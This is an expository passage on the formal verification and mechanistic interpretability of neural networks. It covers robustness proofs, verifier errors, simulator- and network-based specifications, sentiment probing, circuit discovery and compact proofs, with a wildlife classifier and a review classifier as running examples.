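The shop could list acceptable substitutes for each word instead of building boxes from whole sentences. If each of a review's 20 words had five substitutes, there would be 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions. That is too many to test, so a proof covering them all would show much more than testing could. But substitutes that each preserve the review's meaning can change it when combined.

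### What a robustness proof leaves out

Suppose a verifier proves that the charity's classifier outputs "fox" for every image within a small distance of one photograph. This proof shows that the label is constant, but we rely on the person who labelled the photograph to know whether "fox" is correct. If that person and the classifier both mistook a jackal for a fox, the result would still count as a success when certified accuracy is calculated. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so this could affect any certified accuracy measured on ImageNet.

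The proof also covers only the neighbourhood of that photograph. A second photograph of the same fox, taken a moment later, is usually far outside it. If 10,000 values differ by ten brightness levels each, the Euclidean distance between the two photographs is about 3.9, 28 times LipNeXt's smaller distance.

A larger region would cover more photographs, but a large enough one would include images that need a different label. If every value could change by 128 levels, any photograph could become the same plain grey. The regions around a photograph of a fox and a photograph of a dog would then overlap, so no classifier could label both photographs correctly and be robust at that distance around each.

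Even a small edit to a text can change its correct label, as when someone adds "not" to the battery review or changes the product's name. A classifier that kept its label after such edits would be robust to them but wrong, so the shop has to decide which edits shouldn't change the label before it asks for a proof of robustness.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs. The 2025 competition included a benchmark of 50 false properties, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA reported proofs for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the benchmark.

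Another tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems in 2025, far more than the winner. But α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at most 171 of the properties could be true. One of NNV's methods relies on conformal prediction and gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so it can be wrong even if the code has no bugs.

The competition's organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check. Until then, the charity would be wise to run two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement between them.

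### Exact arithmetic and the deployed program

Even a correct proof may be about a slightly different function from the one the charity uses. The mathematics is usually done with exact numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits (floating point) and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result.

Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a network adds up millions of numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders. If two labels have almost equal scores, these rounding differences can change which label the network outputs.

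In the competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another. They published two sets of results, one of which allowed an error of one millionth in the outputs, and two tools swapped places in the ranking between them.

In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the stated limits exactly but let its output miss by up to 0.0001. A counterexample that needed this allowance earned full points but didn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. So in some borderline cases, one tool could earn points for proving a property and another for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept that the right answer in such cases can depend on the software that runs the network.

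Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that current verifiers generally do not guarantee what the deployed program will output. A verifier can allow for rounding in its own calculations and still bound only the output the classifier would give in exact arithmetic, which may differ from the program's output. A partial remedy is to prove that the winning score leads by more than the largest possible rounding error. An engineer would have to bound that error for the particular software and processor, and do so again if either changed.

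A more direct approach is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 verification problems they had written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the problems correctly and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%.

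## Using a simulator or a second network in place of the missing specification

Proving that a label is correct, and not just constant, would require a formula for c(x). Some researchers replace the missing formula with something a computer can evaluate, such as the program that drew the picture or another network. They can then prove correctness, but only as far as the replacement matches human judgement.

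### Correctness stated over scene parameters

A program that draws pictures starts from a description of the scene, so the right answer exists before anyone looks at the picture. Suppose the charity has software that renders wildlife scenes. Its input s lists the species, the animal's pose, the weather and the light, and g(s) is the finished image. The classifier h is correct if

for every scene s, h(g(s)) = species(s).

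A computer can evaluate every term in this formula. The formula also limits the relevant inputs to images that the simulator can render.

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, proposed this for self-driving cars. They split the car's software into a perception part p, which recovers the scene parameters from the image, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. The specification for perception is

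‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

The simulator-based specification requires the recovered parameters to be within ε of those the simulator started from. Engineers would prove this once and could then verify the simpler reasoning part separately for each country's traffic rules.

The trial problem was much simpler. White pixels in a small black-and-white image represented obstacles, and the network had to answer "change direction" if any of them was in the bottom half. The abstract reports a proof, but the experiments section defers the results to a later version. The example also avoids the main difficulty, because "a white pixel in the bottom half" is already a formal specification. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left describing a realistic simulator in logic for later.

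If the charity used this method, it would need human judgement to build the simulator. Someone would have to decide whether the rendered foxes look like foxes and whether the scenes include everything the cameras will record. If the simulator drew foxes only in their summer coats, the proof wouldn't cover foxes in winter coats.

### Generators learned from images

Rendering software is hard to translate into formulas that a verifier accepts, whereas a neural network is already in a suitable form. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, therefore trained a decoder network to turn scene parameters into images. They connected its output to the network they wanted to check, so that the verifier could treat the two as a single network.

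The network under test estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. The scene has two parameters, the distance d and the car's angle θ to the line. The decoder G learned from 10,000 simulator images, each reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. With P for the network under test, the property is

|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

Serrano and colleagues divided the range of scenes into 400 cells. The verifier proved the property for 218 of them, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer in 126. Verification took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. In a second experiment they added a parameter for gaps in the line, used a revised network and allowed an error of 0.5 metres. The verifier proved the property for 37% of cells, compared with 55% in the first experiment.

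This method lets the verifier search over two or three numbers instead of 256 pixels, and each counterexample is a distance and an angle, which an engineer can interpret. But the proof relies on the decoder's accuracy. If the decoder draws the line half a metre out of place, a network that reads the picture correctly will fail, and one that makes the same mistake will pass. Here both networks learned from the same images, so they could well share mistakes.

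Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, handled larger images by leaving image generation out of the verification. Their system, AuditAI, uses a generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Changing some of these numbers might rotate a face or make a sky cloudier. The classifier and the generator share the part that converts an image into a code, so the verifier only has to follow a range of codes through the classifier's remaining layers.

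Verified error is the share of test images for which there is no proof that the classifier gives the right label. For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, it was 2% when the code could change slightly and 43% when the permitted change was four times as large. On 100 ImageNet categories, a fourfold increase in the permitted change raised it from 20% to 89%.

The certificate assumes that every code in the permitted range produces an image of the same condition. Bharadhwaj and colleagues asked online workers to tell real X-rays from generated ones, and the workers did little better than chance on images from the smaller ranges. But an image can look real and still show the wrong condition. A separate pneumonia classifier, trained on real X-rays, agreed with the generator's intended label on 85% of images from the smallest range. Some of the disagreements must be that classifier's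 own errors, but the labels could still be wrong much more often than the 2% suggests.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generators that model real-world changes in the input. Earlier methods of this kind required both the generator and the classifier to be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, but this one also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Its guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, which the paper calls an "obvious limitation".

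Proofs also get harder as codes get longer. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) studied communication networks rather than classifiers. The better of two verifiers proved half of the properties when codes had 16 numbers, but when codes had 64, the two verifiers together proved only one. A generator that produces convincing wildlife photographs would probably need codes with far more than 64 numbers.

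### A stop-sign detector as the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network define the concept. Suppose f reads a car's camera image and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". Engineers train another network, g, to answer "yes" when an image contains a stop sign. They can then write

for every image x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

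Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. The verifier looks for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything other than "slow down".

Xie and colleagues used the stop sign only as an illustration, and their experiments tested a simpler property, that f gives a certain label whenever g recognises that kind of traffic sign or digit. The networks were tiny. For traffic signs, g had three hidden layers of five units and took images of 16 by 16 pixels as input. The verifier proved the property for all ten kinds of sign in all five repetitions. On handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every run except one, which timed out. They think the verifier succeeded on the signs because the images had low resolution. The property also holds if g never recognises anything, so a proof means little unless we know how often g recognises real signs.

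Suppose both networks were trained on summer photographs, and neither recognises a stop sign half covered in snow. For such an image, g outputs "no" and f outputs "accelerate". The formula doesn't constrain f when g outputs "no", so this image isn't a counterexample. The verifier could therefore prove the property for every possible image even though the car would drive past the sign.

The proof does establish that f misses only signs that g also misses. Therefore

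Pr[stop sign and f does not brake] ≤ Pr[stop sign and g answers "no"].

Engineers have to estimate the right-hand side from labelled images. If g misses 40 of 2,000 images with stop signs, or 2%, then f misses at most about 2%. But the engineers could have measured f's miss rate directly by running it on the same 2,000 images, without a proof.

So the proof adds little to what engineers can learn about average performance from a random sample. It is more useful against an attacker, who would have to find an image of a stop sign that fools both networks. It could also reduce the amount of labelling if engineers checked one g thoroughly and then used it to verify many versions of f. However, g's false alarms become part of the specification. If g classifies a red balloon as a stop sign, f has to brake for the balloon, and a better driving network that doesn't brake would fail verification.

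### A bend detector in a steering network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) had earlier applied a similar idea, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, to a network developed by Audi that suggests where a car should steer. They trained a small second network to recognise bends in the road from the values in the steering network's later layers. Verification could then leave out the earlier layers and the pixels.

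They proved that the steering network never suggests going far left when the second network detects a bend to the right, but they could not prove that it never suggests going straight. The proof assumed that values in the later layers stay within limits observed on the training images, so the car's software has to check this while the car is driving.

Cheng and colleagues also account for the second network's mistakes. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend but the second network misses it, the safety claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the steering network behaves safely on any training images the second network missed. For some concepts, such as vehicles in adjacent lanes, the second network did hardly better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the later layers had discarded the information because steering didn't require it.

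### Properties of several networks at once

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that Xie and colleagues had to modify a verifier to accept two networks, because the standard property language describes only one at a time. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) avoids modifying the verifier by merging the networks, and any arithmetic that connects them, into one larger network that an existing verifier can read.

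Such a property is now easier to write down than to prove. One of their examples feeds the output of one network into another. Two verifiers timed out after an hour, and a third rejected the property, probably because it had found a counterexample. When Alberti and colleagues tested whether two networks always give nearly the same output, every verifier timed out. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) likewise concludes that existing methods of this type, including that of Xie and colleagues, cannot scale to large networks or inputs with many values. The method is therefore still far from able to handle the charity's photographs.

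### Regions defined by activation patterns

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* derives the specification from the network under test. Images with the same label tend to switch many of the same ReLU units on and off. To find the pattern for the digit 1, a program runs the network on all the training images of a 1. With a threshold of 0.99, any unit that is on for at least 99% of them must be on, and any unit that is on for at most 1% must be off. The other units may be on or off. An image follows the pattern if it meets these conditions.

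A lower threshold puts conditions on more units, so fewer images follow the pattern. The test set has 1,135 images of a 1 and 8,865 of other digits:

| Threshold | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

At 0.99, the verifier proved that every possible image that follows the pattern gets the label 1, however far it is from any training image. At 1.00, some images that follow the pattern get another label. The proof at 0.99 is a large improvement on regions around training images, which covered none of the test images.

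The proof is still about the network's own units. It shows that certain activity inside the network always leads to the label 1, but not that only images of a 1 cause that activity. The evidence for the second claim is the zero in the table, which comes from human labels. If the charity's network had learned to recognise zebras by their waterholes, its "zebra" pattern would describe waterholes, and the proof could still succeed.

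### Specifications written in words

Vision-language models offer a way to refer to a concept without training a new detector for it. One of them, CLIP, converts both images and captions into embeddings, and places an image close to a caption that describes it. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use it to give meaning to specifications such as

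if the label is "truck", then wheels > ears.

One possible specification requires that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than "ears" in its representation of the image. To measure the strength of "wheels", a program averages CLIP's embeddings of several captions that mention wheels and fits a linear map, z ↦ Mz + d, from the classifier's internal representation to CLIP's. The strength is the cosine of the angle between the mapped representation and the average embedding. The verifier can work on representations instead of pixels, which makes the proof much easier.

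The charity could require "stripes > waterhole" for every photograph labelled "zebra". This might expose a classifier that relies on the background, but only if CLIP's measure of "stripes" agrees with what people see. CLIP does worse on animals against unusual backgrounds, so it might make the same mistakes as the classifier. Mangal and colleagues use statistical tests to check whether the concept strengths match human understanding.

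*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses CLIP in this way. It notes that images and captions occupy separate regions of CLIP's shared space, which is a further complication.

*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) checks a model's written reasoning. Given a medical image, the model writes its findings and a diagnosis. Software translates the findings into logical statements, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from them under a set of clinical rules. GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from published guidelines, and clinicians corrected them.

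The guarantee is only that the report is internally consistent. If the model reports fluid that isn't in the image, the diagnosis can still follow logically from that false finding. The shop could likewise use its labelling guide to prove that "negative" follows from "the product failed", but it would still have to test whether the software had correctly extracted that finding from the review.

### Whether a substitute only moves the problem

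The obvious objection is that the substitute needs checking too. To rely on a proof, the charity has to know that its simulator or second network matches human judgement, so it has to compare the substitute with human labels. It could check the second network against a third, but somebody would then have to check the third, so people eventually have to look at photographs.

One reply is that two networks needn't make the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data and preferably giving it a different design. If g then recognises snowy stop signs and f doesn't, the verifier can find the fault. But independent errors are hard to arrange. Volkov and colleagues found that a network trained on ImageNet's labels repeats many of the labels' mistakes, and two such networks would probably share some of them. Scenes that are rare in one dataset may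 also be rare in another.

Narrowing the range of inputs can also help. The charity's cameras are fixed, so a simulator would need to cover only the local species and a few backgrounds. Xie and colleagues narrow the range with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which tends to do badly on unfamiliar images. Their property applies only to images that the autoencoder reproduces closely. Without this condition, the counterexamples for their digit classifier were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The examples they show after adding the condition look much more like digits. However, the guarantee does not cover real photographs that the autoencoder reproduces badly.

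The strongest reply seems to be that a substitute may be easier to check than the system it specifies. A stop-sign detector only has to answer one yes-or-no question, whereas a driving network has to deal with everything on the road. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could publish specification networks, so the work of checking each one would be shared across many products. This works less well for the charity, because if a network is good enough to define "fox", the charity could usually use it as its classifier.

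### The dispute over world models

Researchers also disagree about how good such substitutes can become. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ambitious programme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. For the charity's task, the world model would have to cover what foxes look like and how a camera records them.

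Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols model it accurately. Dickson doubts that anyone can model complex real situations, or measure their starting conditions, well enough to support strong guarantees.

The two sides agree that a proof is relative to a model. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make a more modest proposal for systems such as self-driving cars. Software would turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and positions, and engineers would concentrate proofs on the steps that follow. Because the list can be wrong, the perception part should report its uncertainty and output "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was designed for. Engineers would rely on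 testing and statistical bounds for this part, rather than a proof about pixels. Zheng and colleagues accept that the link between sensor data and a concept such as "pedestrian" often remains incomplete in open environments.

Optimism about simulators has some basis when the task is to recognise foxes in photographs, because an animal's species doesn't depend on who looks at the photograph, and engineers can improve a simulator by comparing its images with real ones. Classifying reviews as positive or negative is harder to simulate. Whether a review is positive depends on how people understand it, so a world model would have to describe the readers. A language model can generate reviews and label each with the opinion requested in the prompt. But if the requested opinion is mild disappointment, someone still has to read the review and decide whether it is negative.

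## Analysing a network from its weights

Nobody has a formula for the classifier's task, so some methods use a simulator or a second network instead. Analysing the weights requires no such substitute, because together they determine which label the classifier gives to every possible input. But people can't interpret the weights directly, so a complete analysis would turn them into a short description that still predicts the classifier's labels on new inputs.

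Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, ask for explanations in terms from the subject area, which for the charity would be stripes and muzzles rather than pixel values. Ideally an explanation consists of if-then rules. It may be long, and they count the Linux source code as interpretable even though it might overwhelm a developer. They also distinguish local explanations, which cover one prediction, from global ones, which cover the whole network. The shop would need a global explanation to know in advance how its classifier treats sarcasm.

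### Six formulas for three hidden units

Bollig's second network has the same layout as the one that returns the larger of two numbers, but its weights are untidy. Written out, it computes

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07.

For the inputs 3 and 2, the hidden units return 1.39, 1.96 and 1.03, and the output is 3.049. For 4 and 9, they return 3.12, 9.77 and 0, and the output is 9.026.

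To find out what the network does in general, we can work out the linear formula for each combination of ReLUs that are on and off. With all three on, for example, adding up the terms gives 0.994x₁ − 0.002x₂ + 0.07, which is nearly x₁. Three units have eight on-off combinations, and six of them can occur here:

| Units that are on | Output | Example | Output for the example | Larger input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
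| h₁, h₂, h₃ | 0.994x₁ − 0.002x₂ + 0.07 | 3 and 2 | 3.05 | 3 |
| h₁, h₂ | −0.005x₁ + 0.997x₂ + 0.07 | 4 and 9 | 9.03 | 9 |
| h₂ | −0.084x₁ + 0.949x₂ + 0.07 | −10 and 2 | 2.81 | 2 |
| none | 0.07 | −5 and −3 | 0.07 | −3 |
| h₃ | 0.999x₁ − 0.999x₂ + 0.07 | −1 and −2 | 1.07 | −1 |
| h₁, h₃ | 1.078x₁ − 0.951x₂ + 0.07 | 3 and −2 | 5.21 | 3 |

This table is a complete analysis of the network because it gives the output for any input, apart from rounding. The network approximates the larger number only in the first two rows, and even two positive inputs can fall outside them. For example, the last row applies to the inputs 100 and 1, and the output is 106.9.

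The same method soon becomes useless as networks grow. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) analyses a digit classifier with only 24 hidden ReLUs, but these allow up to 2²⁴ on-off combinations. A table like the one above could need 16.8 million rows, each with a formula over 784 pixel values. It would still be exact, but too large to help anyone understand the network.

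### Numbers with several meanings

Programmers cope with long programs by giving each variable one meaning, so a variable called "price" holds a price wherever it appears. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues pointed out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that neurons have no such clear meanings. They considered large models too big and complex to analyse mathematically.

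One reason is that a network can represent more things than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose a layer has only two numbers with which to represent three features of a review:

- praise, as (1, 0);
- batteries, as (−0.5, 0.87);
- a question, as (−0.5, −0.87).

The first number changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning on its own. If a review has only one of the features, the pair of numbers still identifies it. But a review that asks a question about batteries has two features and gives (−1, 0), the exact opposite of the pair for praise. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and it works well only if few features are present at once.

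The computation is also spread over many layers. A network may represent "good" as positive in an early layer and change this in a later one, after processing the "not" before it. An analyst who looks at only one layer will miss such changes. Researchers therefore usually study one feature or one task at a time.

### Probing for a sentiment direction

The shop could first look for sentiment in the numbers inside its network. Suppose one layer represents each word with two numbers, and that positive words average (4, 5) and negative words average (1, 1). The difference between these averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction d = (0.6, 0.8).

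A new word at (5, 3) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4. The two averages score 6.4 and 1.4, so the new word counts as positive because its score is above the halfway point of 3.9. This is a simple form of probing, which means reading a property off a network's internal numbers.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that represents sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models. They filled a template for short film reviews with positive or negative words and compared five ways of finding the direction. In GPT-2's first layer, the five directions had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, where 1 means the same direction. One method needed only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives.

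Tigges and colleagues then tried the directions on ordinary web text. GPT-4 judged whether the words with the most extreme scores were positive or negative, and the scores matched its judgement for 78% to 89% of them. In sentences such as "You never fail", the kind on which the shop's word-list rule failed, the score of the negated word usually changed sign between the first and tenth layers. They didn't work out how the network makes that change.

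### Does the network use the direction?

A probe can find information that has no effect on the output. A review classifier might represent the type of product without using it to choose a label. To test whether a direction matters, an analyst has to change the activations along it and check whether the output changes.

Let a be the network's internal numbers for "This movie was great" and b those for "This movie was terrible". The analyst replaces a with

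a + ((b − a) · d) d.

This replaces the first sentence's sentiment score with the second's and leaves every component orthogonal to d unchanged. If the network relies on d, its output should change.

The best direction that Tigges and colleagues found changed the answer in every pair of artificial reviews. On 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews, it did so 53.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for the simple difference between averages and 0.6% for a random direction. The most successful method was trained to change the answers, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit.

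They also removed the sentiment direction at every word and every layer of a Pythia model. On reviews the model had originally classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Guessing would give 50%, so the direction accounts for 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%.

That is strong evidence that the model uses this direction, but weaker evidence that anyone understands the model. The shop would know where the network represents much of its sentiment estimate, but not how it computes that estimate for a sarcastic review.

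### What a single direction leaves out

Du, Shi and colleagues (October 2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how much information about sentiment is lost by using only one direction in newer models. They had GPT-4o write matching positive and negative accounts of 221 events, such as a changed restaurant booking. Each account had eight versions, four in different tones and four for different readers, giving 3,536 texts.

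For each pair, Du and colleagues subtracted the model's internal numbers for the negative text from those for the positive text. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average differences for tone and for readership aligned closely with a shared sentiment direction, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But for a typical single pair, this direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the difference's squared length.

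Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. Suppose one pair has the difference (3, 4) and another has (3, −4). The average difference is (3, 0), which lies exactly along the first axis. But the first axis accounts for only 9 of the 25 units of squared length in each difference, or 36%.

Some of the remainder is meaningful. When Du and colleagues added the part associated with a particular tone to Llama's internal numbers, judges who didn't know which text was which found the altered text a better match for that tone in 92.8% of comparisons. The outputs kept the requested sentiment 98.7% of the time. A single direction may therefore be enough to predict many labels, but a complete analysis would also have to explain how tone interacts with sentiment.

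### A circuit for short film reviews

A circuit is a set of parts inside a network that together produce a certain behaviour. Tigges and colleagues traced one in the smallest GPT-2 model by replacing the output of one attention head at a time to see which heads affected the answer. Attention heads carry information from one word to another.

The reviews followed the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the model had to supply the next word. Nine of its 144 heads did most of the work:

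1. Some heads pick up sentiment from the adjective and the verb.
2. Some of them copy it to the second "movie".
3. Later heads collect it from all three words and pass it to the end of the text, where the model chooses between words like "great" and "terrible".

The researchers replaced the circuit's information from the adjective and verb with that from a review of the opposite sentiment. This reversed the answer 97% of the time. Replacing only the part along the sentiment direction reversed it 58.3% of the time, so the circuit also carries relevant information in other directions.

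This is about as close to a readable account as the shop could hope for, but it covers only one sentence pattern. In stories about two people's tastes, a larger Pythia model stored much of the sentiment at commas. Changing only what it stored there had nearly the same effect as changing what it stored at the words before the commas. With 22 irrelevant tokens inserted after each opinion, the full stop that ended the opinion mattered 15% more than its words, so the explanation for a short review may be wrong for a long one.

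Tigges and colleagues say they probably missed some of the circuitry. They focused on attention heads and left most other units for later work.

### Circuits in image classifiers

An analyst of an image classifier can start with the convolutional filters in its first layer. A filter with weights 1 and −1 subtracts each pixel's brightness from its neighbour's. Two pixels of brightness 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.7, and two equal pixels give 0, so the filter detects edges.

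A filter in the next layer might add up edges at regular distances, which would make it respond to stripes. If the charity's network gives that filter a large weight for "zebra", the analyst can hypothesise that the network recognises zebras partly by their stripes. The analyst can test this by setting the filter's output to zero and checking whether zebras lose their label, or by showing the network a striped fence and checking whether it labels the fence "zebra". In deeper layers, a filter can combine hundreds of others, and the analyst can no longer tell from its weights what it might detect.

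Hadad and colleagues automate the search for the parts that matter. Their program starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time by setting its output to zero. If the correct label's score stays within a fixed tolerance of the original, the program leaves that part out. The parts that remain at the end form the circuit.

The result depends on how the program checks the scores. The usual method checks them on only a few images. Hadad and colleagues instead join the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that the circuit's score stays close to the network's for every image in a small region around each of three photographs.

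| Task | Parts in the network | Circuit found by sampling | Of these circuits, share that held across the region | Circuit found by proof | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

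The circuit sizes and times are averages. Sampling took less than a second per circuit, but most of the circuits it produced failed to match the network somewhere in the region. The proved circuits matched the network throughout the region and had only one to three more parts.

However, each of them covers only inputs close to three images. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of the digit images change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, and a circuit that includes nearly the whole network explains very little. The digit classifier has just 10,479 weights, and they acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

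A circuit is also only a list of parts, so the charity would still have to work out what each of the 19 filters detects and how they combine.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Even a circuit that passes its tests may not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. It has six parts and combines their results with "exclusive or" (⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of the results are 1:

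x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₂)

Equal terms cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂. The first part alone computes x₂, and so do the second and fourth parts together, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no parts, and neither would compute x₂ if any of its parts were removed.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same difficulty in language models, where different ways of analysing a behaviour can yield different circuits, and considers it perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. It also questions the common assumption that each part performs only one operation. If the charity finds a circuit that leads from stripes to "zebra", the network may still have another that leads from the waterhole to "zebra".

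### Dictionaries of features

Probing and circuit tracing usually start from something the analyst already has in mind. A method called dictionary learning instead tries to list everything a layer represents. It writes the layer's numbers a as a sum of many fixed directions,

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where m is larger than the number of values in a. Each direction d is a feature, and its strength f shows how strongly the feature is present. A training program chooses the directions so that the sum stays close to a while nearly all the strengths are zero.

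Zeros are required because many different sums give the same result. In the example of praise, batteries and questions, a review with a battery strength of 2 and zeros for the other two features gives (−1, 1.74). Strengths of 1, 3 and 1 for the three features give the same two numbers. The program favours the first set because it uses only one feature.

Someone then has to name each feature by looking at the texts or images in which it is strongest. At one minute per feature, naming a million features would take one person about eight years of full-time work. An analyst can test a name by using it to predict where the feature will appear in new examples. The analyst can also test the whole dictionary by putting the approximate sum back into the network in place of a and measuring how much accuracy falls. If the accuracy of the shop's classifier fell from 94% to 80%, the features would leave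 a substantial part of its behaviour unexplained.

Tigges and colleagues started from sentiment partly because this takes much less work than interpreting a long list. They suspect, though, that their sentiment direction could split into several more specific features. The shop might find separate features for praise of a product and praise of its delivery, and the number of features would then depend partly on how finely the analyst divided them.

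### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps to prove something. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this test to a one-layer transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies, whose average accuracy was 99.92%.

Their explanation has two steps. The model gives larger numbers more weight, and then copies the number with the most weight. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the largest number is 21 and the other three are all 20, the 21 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the total weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

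This allows a much shorter proof. Because the model averages over its inputs, the researchers could show that it handles a sequence correctly if it correctly handles certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. The proof then needs to check at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of values instead of all 16.8 million sequences.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
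|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the rest of the explanation as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because they treat parts of the model as simpler than they are. The crude bounds in the last row also let one number take different values in different parts of the same calculation, which is how interval propagation lost precision on the maximum network.

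A few of the shortest proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only almost zero, because the researchers had replaced each weight table with a simpler one and then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst way. Suppose 100 errors of up to 0.01 each affect a score that leads by 0.5. In the worst case they add up to 1 and change the answer, but if their signs are random, they usually add up to about 0.1 or less and leave it unchanged. A proof has to rule out the worst case, and the researchers knew of nothing except the exact weights that would make the errors cancel.

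The result suggests that explanations are valuable, but it depends on the task. "The largest of four numbers" is a formal specification, so a computer can define accuracy without human judgement. For the review classifier, understanding the network could shorten a proof of robustness but could not produce a proof of accuracy, because c(x) would still be missing.

### How hard it is to explain a prediction

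Computer scientists have also asked how hard it is to compute an explanation by any method. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) set out three common questions about a prediction. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" if a review has at least three of five features, and a particular review has the first four.

- A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that fixes the label, whatever happens to the others. Any three of the four features that are present will do, so the smallest has size 3.
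- A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that can change the label. Removing two of the four features leaves only two, so the smallest has size 2.
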